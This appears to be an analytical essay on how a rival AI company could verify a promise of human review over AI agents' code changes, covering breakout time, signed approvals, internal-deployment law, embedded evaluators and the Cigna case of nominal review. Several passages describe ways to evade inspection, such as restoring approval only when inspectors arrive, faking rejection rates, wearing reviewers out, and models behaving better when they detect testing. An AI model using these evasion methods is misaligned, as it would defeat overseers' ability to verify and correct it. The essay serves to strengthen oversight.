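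Surprise inspections would help less with autonomy settings than with chips. Birch can't move 50,000 chips while the inspectors walk from the front gate to the server room, but an administrator can switch the approval step back on in that time. The system might even do this automatically when it detects an inspection, much as the software in Volkswagen's cars turned on full emissions controls when it detected an emissions test.

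However, every change that went through without a review is still in the code's history after Birch restores the setting, and Birch would have to hide it or invent an approval for it. So the inspectors' best chance is to find a gap in the records, or to have live access before they arrive.

### How long would it take for defection to pay off?

In arms control, "breakout time" is how long a state would need to make enough material for a nuclear bomb. For an oversight commitment, it is the time between deciding to defect and gaining a decisive advantage from defecting. Changing the setting takes seconds, but building up the advantage takes much longer.

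Suppose Birch and Alder start level, and Birch needs a six-month lead to be decisively ahead. If Birch works *s* times as fast as Alder once it drops review, then after *t* months it is (*s* − 1) × *t* months ahead. The breakout time is therefore 6 ÷ (*s* − 1) months.

It is hard to know *s*. If an agent needs an hour for each change, the chain of ten changes that waits 20 hours for reviewers takes 30 hours with review and 10 without. If all of Birch's work sped up that much, *s* would be 3 and the breakout time three months. But dropping review doesn't make a training run finish sooner or give Birch more chips. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more sets of code changes. If that gain applied to research as a whole, *s* would be 1.25 and the breakout time two years. With a 10% gain, the breakout time would be five years.

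None of these is a forecast. The 25% may partly reflect which customers chose auto mode, and more code doesn't mean proportionally more progress. But the formula assumes a constant speed. If faster research produced better agents that sped up research further, the breakout time would be shorter.

Birch can break a promise of human review in a second, but the promise isn't hopeless, because Alder might have months or years to notice. In the nuclear case, part of that time is spent on preparations that outsiders have some chance of seeing, such as enriching uranium, whereas everything Birch does in that time looks like ordinary work. Birch can also stop early. If it drops review for a year at the 25% rate and then restores it, it is compliant again and keeps a three-month lead. Alder's one comfort is that it could drop its own reviewers just as fast.

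### Could a cryptographic key prove that a person approved?

One reply to all this is that the approval step needn't be an ordinary setting. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, describes a design, not yet fully built, that uses passkeys. A passkey is a way of logging in with a secret key that never leaves a person's device, usually unlocked with a fingerprint or PIN. The key produces signatures that others can check but not forge. Applied to Birch, the design would work as follows:

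1. An engineer signs a "mandate", which limits what the agent may do and lists the actions that need fresh approval.
2. When the agent wants to take a listed action, a separate program that the agent doesn't control sends a summary of it to the engineer's phone.
3. The engineer approves, and the key signs that one action. Nobody can reuse the signature for another.
4. The server that stores the training code checks the signature, and refuses the change if there isn't a valid one.

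The separate program also keeps a chain of records, each tied to the one before, so deleting one leaves a detectable gap.

A signed authorisation doesn't show that the machine was genuine, so Alder would also need evidence that Birch's machines were running the agreed software. Attestation can provide this by using a chip's security features to verify the software on a machine, much as it could for a training run. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) proposes attaching a recent attestation to each action's record, so that Birch can't reuse an old one from a day when it was complying. Alder would still need the signed authorisation, because attesting the machine doesn't show that anyone authorised the action.

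This would be an improvement because it would cover the days between inspections. If Birch switched off the approval step, there would be unsigned changes or a gap in the chain. If everything worked, Alder would know that no change had entered that server without a signature from a key held by a person.

It still wouldn't detect changes to another copy of the code. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) finds the same limit in a company's log of its agents' external actions. An auditor can compare the log with an independent record, but can't rule out actions that bypassed every recorded path.

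The design also addresses different threats from those that matter in a mutual promise. Ganesan wants to stop hackers and malicious text from misusing an agent, but does not try to stop attackers with administrator rights on a developer's machine, physical attacks on the secure hardware, or people who knowingly approve harmful actions. In a mutual promise, Birch could do all three, because it is the administrator, owns the hardware and employs the approvers. A version for cloud computing isolates the agent's code in secure hardware, which would make tampering harder, but Birch would still choose who holds the keys.

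Most importantly, a signature proves that someone used a key, but it doesn't prove that a person judged the change. One employee working six hours a day could sign all 10,000 changes by approving one about every two seconds. In Anthropic's test, 910 of the 1,053 testers approved the dangerous command, and a system like Ganesan's would have recorded 910 valid signatures. An attacker can also target the person instead of the key. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. This is why *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether overseers detect problems and how well they intervene, not just whether they have a button to click.

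### Isn't heavy automation hard to undo?

Another reply is that a company may find it easy to change the setting back but hard to replace the staff who did the reviewing. If Birch lets its agents run alone for a year, it will probably stop paying most of its 417 reviewers. Suppose it keeps 14. When the inspectors come, Birch can switch the approval step back on at once, but those 14 people can review only 336 of the day's 10,000 changes at 15 minutes each.

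The workload may also have grown. If the agents now propose 25% more changes, proper review would take about 521 people, more than Birch originally employed. Hiring and training them would take months, and anyone checking payrolls, office space and job advertisements could see if they were missing. In OpenAI's snapshot, a return to manual approval would raise interruptions from 3 to 720 in every 10,000 actions, and engineers would almost certainly notice.

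This is a good reply, and it limits the earlier argument. If Birch has defected completely and for a long time, it can quickly restore only nominal review, and counting its reviewers would probably reveal this.

But Birch can avoid leaving this trace by keeping the reviewers. It would save no wages but still gain speed, which may be worth more in a race. Also, many reviewers will be engineers who review for only part of the day, so a staff list won't show how much of their time goes to reviewing. The fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session at Anthropic, for instance, could have happened without anyone leaving.

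Defection leaves the weakest trace when it is partial. If Birch skips review for the 1,000 changes a day it most wants to speed up and reviews the other 9,000 properly, it saves 250 hours of reviewing a day, or 36 minutes for each of 417 people.

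## What can outsiders see of oversight inside an AI company?

The 1,000 changes a day that Birch no longer reviews are edits its own AI agents make to its code, on its own machines. Customers don't see them. Using agents this way is an example of internal deployment, which means a company's use of its own AI systems inside the company, including unreleased ones.

After a public release, users report problems, researchers test the product, journalists write about it and competitors study it, whether or not the company wants them to. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal deployment creates none of these signals, so outsiders know only what the company decides to tell them. This can go on for months. Pistillo (2026) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

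Alder wouldn't learn much from studying Birch's released products either. According to Kwon and Casper, companies often use "helpful-only" versions of their models internally, which comply with any request, and may let these versions edit code or start training runs. Employees with the right permissions can also rewrite a system's instructions.

Kwon and Casper count a system as internally deployed only if nobody outside the company can use it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, prefer to include any model a developer uses for sensitive internal work, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can use it too. The broader definition suits an oversight commitment better, because if Birch's agents rewrite the training code without review, it makes no difference whether customers can also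 use the model.

Outsiders know the figures on falling human intervention at Anthropic and on automatic approval at OpenAI because the companies disclosed them. But a company that volunteers such figures also chooses which ones to withhold.

### What the law reaches

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Kwon and Casper find the two laws' provisions on internal use nearly identical. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must review its assessments when it decides to release a model or to "use it extensively internally". Every quarter, it must send officials a confidential summary of these assessments of risk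 from internal use.

Neither law defines "extensively". Birch could describe its agents as an experiment even while they make 10,000 changes a day. Kwon and Casper call this gap scope ambiguity and think it arises because product regulation assumes that a company develops something before deploying it. An agent that improves the next model does both at once.

They also point out that companies show compliance at fixed moments while their internal systems keep changing. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March its abilities may be quite different, but the company needn't have disclosed anything if its own criteria treated each change as minor. At Birch, 900,000 code changes would go through in the 90 days between summaries.

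Officials still know less than the companies they oversee. In both states they receive summaries rather than the underlying data, and neither law provides an independent way to check them. New York also requires large developers to register, so officials know which companies to watch but not what systems those companies run internally. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code and model weights, but they would first need to know which companies to ask.

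Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further on checking. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor who can examine records can verify more than an official who reads a summary. How useful an audit would be to Alder would depend on whether it covered human review and whether Alder could see the result.

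It is less clear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system "into service", which can include supplying it for the company's own use. Kwon and Casper think this probably covers internal deployment. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that this shouldn't protect a company that uses AI to speed up commercial development. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, and companies could argue that their internal use falls under this exclusion. Pistillo examines both exceptions and calls the question open.

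Even if the EU AI Act applies, European regulators may not see much. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires detailed reports only when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper say that when a model stays inside the company, regulators mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety processes.

None of the provisions these works describe requires a company to disclose how much human review takes place. Charnock and colleagues write that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what companies should disclose about internal deployments. The Code comes closest, since a model report must describe how the company uses the model, including to develop and oversee other models. Birch could probably satisfy that requirement with one sentence saying that agents write training code under staff supervision. The state laws mention oversight, but the wording Kwon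 and Casper quote is about models that get around it rather than companies that switch it off.

### What companies could measure and disclose

Better reporting rules would need measurable quantities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and how this affects progress and oversight. It defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets. It also distinguishes the oversight a company achieves from its capacity for oversight. A count of Birch's reviewers can show only that capacity.

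Four of the measures mainly track automation and progress: test scores on AI research tasks, the yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given result, how a company divides its computing power among activities, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. Two more help show how much oversight the work needs. One compares how well AI systems perform alone with how well people and mixed teams perform, and its results depend heavily on the tasks and on how expert the people are. The other tests models for misbehaviour such as sabotage. Companies and outside organisations already run tests of both kinds, but models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave better when they do.

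The other eight measures relate more directly to human oversight. The table adds one that Charnock and colleagues propose, the share of training pipeline changes that a human expert reviews.

| Measure | Who holds the data | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training changes that an expert reviews, and how | The company, in its code and review records | The company decides what counts as a change and as a review |
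| List of what agents may do with and without approval | The company's engineering and security teams | Practice may differ from the written rules, and approval may be a formality |
| Researchers' time, including time spent reviewing AI output | The company, through software on employees' computers | Time at a screen doesn't show attention, and thinking away from it goes unrecorded |
| Share of AI-made outputs with defects, by level of review | The company, in its code and incident records | It counts only defects that someone finds, and a quick glance may count as review |
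| AI's part in major decisions, such as starting a training run | Researchers, through company surveys | Answers are subjective, and staff may play down AI's role |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | The company's monitoring systems | A low count may mean that the monitors miss things |
| Share of deliberate sabotage that oversight catches in tests | The company, or testers it lets in | A test environment may be unlike real work |
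| Number and seniority of researchers | The company's staff records, and partly public sites such as LinkedIn | Funding or strategy can change it, and it mostly shows capacity |
| Staff views on how much AI helps with tasks, including review | Employees, through company surveys | People misjudge their own productivity |

Charnock and colleagues suggest prioritising four disclosures: the share of changes that are reviewed, how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards the company has, and which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it plans to respond. Their full list covers capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and includes how long agents usually run without human steering, what the company forbids them to do and who can use them. They suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, with a general version for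 the public and a detailed one for regulators or trusted evaluators.

The share of changes that people review is almost exactly what Alder wants to know, but Birch can easily distort it. Suppose people at Birch review 9,000 of 10,000 changes a day, or 90%. If Birch records the 1,000 skipped changes as ten large bundles, it can report that people reviewed 9,000 of 9,010 changes, or 99.9%.

Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together, because each can make up for weaknesses in the others. If Birch reports that people reviewed all 10,000 of a day's changes, and its time-tracking software records 800 hours of reviewing that day, the average review took 4.8 minutes, which would show that Birch had broken a promise of 15-minute reviews. A company trying to cheat would therefore have to falsify several sets of figures and keep them consistent.

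Birch would still produce all of those figures itself. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that companies would collect most of the data, that outsiders might struggle to verify it, and that companies might understate automation to avoid government intervention. But Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because published reports leave a record that others can use if the claims prove false. I find this less convincing when companies are rivals, since Birch might gain its lead before anyone discovers the false claim.

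Some ways of protecting companies' secrets would also remove the information a rival needs. Chan and colleagues suggest governments could collect the more sensitive measures confidentially and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. A total might help a government see how fast automation is spreading, but if it combined figures from ten companies, Alder couldn't tell which one had stopped reviewing.

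Honest disclosure could weaken the promise too. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company revealed a large shift of computing power to internal use, competitors might speed up their own AI research. If Birch truthfully reported that its share of reviewed changes had fallen from 100% to 90%, Alder might speed up its research too.

### To check the review, someone has to see the code

To give outsiders better evidence of human review, a company usually has to reveal more information. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) identifies this tradeoff between transparency and security as the main obstacle to arms control. If one side needs more information than the other can safely reveal, they cannot reach a deal, even if both would prefer one.

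A count may be enough for chips, but human review is harder to verify. Birch could give Alder the daily number of approvals, which would reveal little about Birch's work but would be weak evidence of review. Adding the times of the approvals and the reviewers' names would show that someone clicked "approve", but it would also reveal which projects were busy. To judge whether a reviewer understood a change, the inspector would need to see the change, the reviewer's comments and probably the experiment behind it.

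Birch may most want to speed up the same changes it most wants to hide from a rival. If inspectors agree to stay away from its most secret projects, Birch can cheat most easily on those projects.

One option is for a company to show its code to someone who doesn't work for a rival. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company gives outside evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions. Kwon and Casper note that such intermediaries need secure facilities, suitable expertise and rules to protect trade secrets, but that other high-stakes industries have solved similar problems.

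Delaying disclosure can also help. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving some information to auditors immediately and to the public later. Birch could similarly let Alder see old code after it had lost most of its commercial value, but that code would be poor evidence of what Birch was doing when Alder saw it.

The reader could also be an AI system. Scher and Thiergart suggest that one trusted by both sides might evaluate a rival's model and report only the result. A similar system could read Birch's code and review comments on a sealed computer and report to Alder whether the reviews looked genuine. This would be better suited to verifying human review than most technical methods, because the system could assess the content of a comment as well as check whether someone signed it. But Scher and Thiergart say it would require favourable developments in AI, and both companies would have to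 trust a system that one of them might have trained.

### Evaluators inside the company

In 2026 companies began trying out human intermediaries. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests couldn't have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its models. Human review is one such procedure, and testing a finished model doesn't show whether anyone followed it.

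METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had already tried a broader approach. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, as Amodei had promised in September. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto publication. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

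The new terms are an improvement on those that applied to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could redact any part of the review or block its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but Alder would want to know what would happen if the findings were worse.

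OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with four organisations, which it announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are narrower, and each organisation has its own task:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It is investigating whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can provoke this, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would give it away.
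- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. The two have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce is spending six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

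*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of its publication terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

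Mowshowitz welcomes the four assessments but argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge of employee-level access, and adds that Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. This reading seems fair, since each assessor gets what its own assignment requires. The rule on conversations is a particular problem for human review. If a reviewer admitted that "we stopped reading these in June", that could be the best evidence available, but Apollo might be unable to publish it under these terms.

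None of OpenAI's four assessments is mainly about how much of the company's code people review. Alder could learn from them whether a company's models try to escape oversight, but not necessarily whether its engineers still provide that oversight. METR's role at Anthropic may be broader, because Amodei's pledge covered the company's commitments as well as its models. If Anthropic promised a rival that people would review certain changes, METR could reasonably ask to check that they did.

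### Why this doesn't yet reassure a rival

Suppose METR had a team inside Birch and reported that Birch was reviewing its changes. METR would have seen the evidence, but Alder would have only METR's word. Alder would need to believe that METR had looked in the right places, understood what it saw, and could have said so if Birch had not been reviewing its changes.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published before Anthropic announced the details, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. It quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't end its supervision because it dislikes the findings.

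Staff numbers seem the least serious concern for this job. If six evaluators each spent six hours a day checking Birch's records, at 15 minutes per change, they could check 144 of the 10,000 daily changes. If 1% of changes had gone unreviewed, a day's sample would have about a 77% chance of including at least one of them, and a working week's sample over 99%. In practice the evaluators would have other work to do, but a small team could still find outright skipping on this scale. They would also need a complete list of changes and a way to recognise nominal review.

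Authority matters more, because Birch could invite evaluators in while it was complying, cite their favourable report, and end the arrangement before it began to cheat. If Alder heard that the arrangement had ended, it could treat that as a warning. But OpenAI's pilots are supposed to end after weeks or months anyway, so a rival would learn nothing from their ending.

Access can still be useful without such guarantees. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An outsider could hardly have found them from published reports. The findings help Anthropic fix its defences, which is a different purpose from satisfying a competitor. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if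 evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight in decisions.

A fairly simple change would make the arrangement more useful to a rival. METR already works inside Anthropic and has an agreement with OpenAI, so one evaluator could in principle ask both companies the same questions. Alder and Birch could write the evaluator's access into their agreement, so that neither could narrow or end it alone. The evaluator could read each company's code and tell the other only whether that company had kept the promise, broken it, or prevented a proper check. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If the method were repeatable, Alder could ask for a second evaluator when it doubted the first.

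This would reduce but not eliminate the conflict between transparency and security. An evaluator who reads both companies' research code becomes an attractive target for spies, and may find it hard to keep one company's ideas out of conversations with the other's engineers.

### What employees can tell outsiders

Whistleblower programmes and interviews can help verify human review as well as limits on computing power. Scher and Thiergart expect both methods to be effective, say they have strong precedent, and think they can verify many kinds of claim, including claims about how a company develops its models. Without reading any code, an interviewer could ask ten of Birch's engineers how many changes they approved yesterday and when they last rejected one.

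This works only if employees can answer safely. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

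The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, but said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

It isn't clear from the public record which account is right. A company has good reasons to stop employees from sharing secrets carelessly, even with an evaluator. But whoever was right, a reviewer at Birch who isn't sure what they may tell METR, and has seen people lose their jobs after a dispute that involved it, may decide to say nothing.

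Suppose Birch ordered all 417 reviewers to stop reading changes, and each independently had a 1% chance of telling an outsider. The chance that at least one of them told would be about 98%. If fear cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance that anyone told would fall to about 34%. If Birch had told only ten trusted people, it would be about 10%, even at 1% each. Real employees talk to one another, so their choices wouldn't be independent, but outsiders would still be much less likely to hear about a broken commitment that only a few people knew about.

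Legal protection for employees who raise concerns is patchy. Kwon and Casper report that SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for concerns. An engineer who spends the day approving code may not be one of the protected employees. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law.

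In their oversight commitment, Alder and Birch could list questions that any reviewer may answer privately for the evaluator without the company's permission. They could also agree that the evaluator would hear about any reviewer's dismissal and could interview that person afterwards. This would protect most trade secrets, since a reviewer can say "I approved 900 changes yesterday" without describing any of them.

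## How can real review be told from nominal review?

An evaluator can detect some nominal review by asking how many changes a reviewer approved and how long it took. A reviewer who approved 900 changes in six hours spent an average of 24 seconds on each. That may be enough to check a corrected typo, but not to judge whether a new rule for selecting training data is sound.

So far Birch has cheated by letting some changes skip review altogether. It can also defect partially, by keeping a person at every approval step but giving that person less time, information or authority. Reviewers have less time for each change if Birch employs fewer of them or lets the agents propose more changes. They have less information if they see a two-line summary instead of the code and the test results. They have less authority if anyone who rejects a change must explain the decision to the manager whose project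 it delays. Each of these cuts saves time and makes the review more nominal, and Birch can make them all without changing its approval settings.

### What an approval log records

A typical log entry contains the change number, the reviewer's name, the time and the word "approved". Suppose one of Birch's engineers reads a change, runs it, thinks for three minutes and approves it. Another engineer approves the next change after glancing at it while on the phone. The two entries would look alike, even if they were cryptographically signed.

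A reviewer who never rejects anything may not be reading, but the rejection rate also depends on how good the agents are. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) observed developers working with a coding agent, who looked through the edited lines after 67% of the responses that changed code and rejected the changes only 10% of the time. As Birch's agents improve, honest reviewers will reject less, and their log will look more like a careless reviewer's. Birch could also fake a plausible rejection rate by telling its reviewers to reject three changes in every hundred at random.

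### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. Over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Laws and regulations in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system used a list of the tests and procedures the company accepted for each diagnosis, and flagged claims that didn't match. According to former employees, doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

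The doctors therefore had almost no time and very little information. Their authority is less clear. Nothing in the report suggests that Cigna forbade them to approve a claim, but every month the company sent them a scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that reviewing each denial would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

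Patients saw only a letter with a doctor's signature. One patient, a physician named Nick van Terheyden, suspected from the vague wording that nobody had looked carefully at the case. Van Terheyden appealed twice over a $350 blood test, and seven months after the test an outside reviewer decided that Cigna should pay. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so most wrong denials would have gone unchallenged.

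Internal documents and anonymous former employees revealed the practice when the system was more than ten years old. Cigna had named PxDx in a 2016 denial letter to a patient who later sued, but the patient reported learning what Cigna was doing only from the 2023 article.

An internal spreadsheet showed that one medical director had denied 121,000 claims in two months. If the director had done nothing else for eight hours every working day, each claim could have had about ten seconds. Anyone with the spreadsheet could have worked this out and suspected that the review was nominal without reading any patient's file, but outsiders didn't have the spreadsheet.

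Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them and said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said nobody was refused care, because the reviews took place after treatment. It didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers. Its lawyers later called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

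Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their policies said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, a promise of human review much like Birch's. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed. Its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) held that the policy's wording doesn't allow an algorithm to make the decision while a medical director merely "pushes the button".

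In the same order, the judge ruled partly for Cigna, dismissing all the claims for unpaid benefits. Three of the six plaintiffs, including the one the case is named after, also lost their claims about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that PxDx denials always came with a particular letter and that these three hadn't received one, and they had no evidence to the contrary. So half of the people who sued over nominal review had apparently been through some other process and couldn't tell from the outside.

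No court has yet decided whether the main allegations are true. At this stage, according to Courthouse News, a judge asks only whether a claim is plausible. Finding out whether it is true takes a lot of work. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, and the schedule put the trial in November 2027, more than four and a half years after the article. A Law360 case record lists a second class action in Connecticut, which Cigna has also asked the court to dismiss.

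The case is partly encouraging for a verifier, because review this nominal leaves obvious evidence in a company's own records, and a few former employees were willing to talk. But Alder can't make Birch hand over two million pages, and a company that expects an inspector to check its average review time can keep it well above 1.2 seconds.

### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing when the effects on them are legal or similarly serious. A company might try to escape this rule by having an employee click "approve". To prevent this, guidance from the EU's data protection working party, quoted in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022), requires oversight to be meaningful and not just a "token gesture",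 carried out by someone with the competence and authority to change the decision. Somebody who signs 50 denials in ten seconds would probably fail this test, whatever their qualifications.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. This requirement is mostly about what a person would be able to do, unlike the GDPR test, which is about what a person contributed to a decision. Birch could give its reviewers every ability on the Article 14 list and still leave them 43 seconds to review each change.

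*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* discusses the two articles together and gives two conditions, taken from the theory of human control, for the safeguard to be real. Under "tracking", the system's behaviour responds to the human's reasons. Under "tracing", someone can follow the behaviour back to a person who understood it and could influence it. Birch's log meets half of the tracing condition, because every change leads back to a named engineer, but it contains no evidence that the engineer understood the change.

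Neither article is likely to cover Birch's training code, since Article 22 protects individuals from decisions about them and Article 14 of the AI Act applies only to listed high-risk uses. Alder and Birch could still copy the tests into their agreement. An inspector could then check a reviewer's competence from their work history, the information they have from what appears on their screen, and their authority partly from what happened to colleagues who rejected changes. It would be much harder to check whether the reviewer uses that competence, information and authority in routine reviews.

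### How often do honest reviewers catch errors?

Careful reviewers also miss many errors, so Alder can't treat a missed error as a sign of nominal review. One cause is automation bias, the habit of trusting an answer because a machine gave it. Its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

The experiment closest to Birch's situation appeared in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026). Thirty-six programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke one of the stated requirements. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks didn't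 prove the code was correct.

Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases they made at least one check beyond the compulsory one, such as running an example or asking the agent to look again. But many of these checks couldn't have exposed the defect, and in five cases participants produced evidence of the defect and didn't recognise it. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

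An inspector with the logs from this experiment would have seen people apparently doing their jobs in almost every case. Keystroke rates and cursor movements didn't show whether a participant had dealt with the defect, and eye-tracking and heart measurements didn't show it reliably. Time was more informative, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they dealt with the defect and 5.8 when they didn't. Part of that gap may be the time it takes to repair a defect after finding it. And if Birch knew that inspectors were looking at time, its reviewers could leave each change open for longer.

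The 39% doesn't predict how Birch's engineers would do, because the tasks were short and artificial. Success ranged from 8% on the hardest defect to 75% on the easiest. Programmers who called themselves beginners resolved 17% of the defects, compared with 57% for advanced ones.

Training people to use AI doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, it involved 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, but the researchers had inserted serious errors into its advice for some of the doctors. According to Patel, who writes a newsletter on medical AI, doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for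 their reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored about 14 percentage points lower.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. The system was simulated and erred far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so these figures don't apply directly to practice.

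The way a company sets up the work also affects how often reviewers correct the AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong made fewer corrections. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no effect. Birch could therefore weaken its reviews by requiring a short form for each rejection, and defend the form as good record-keeping.

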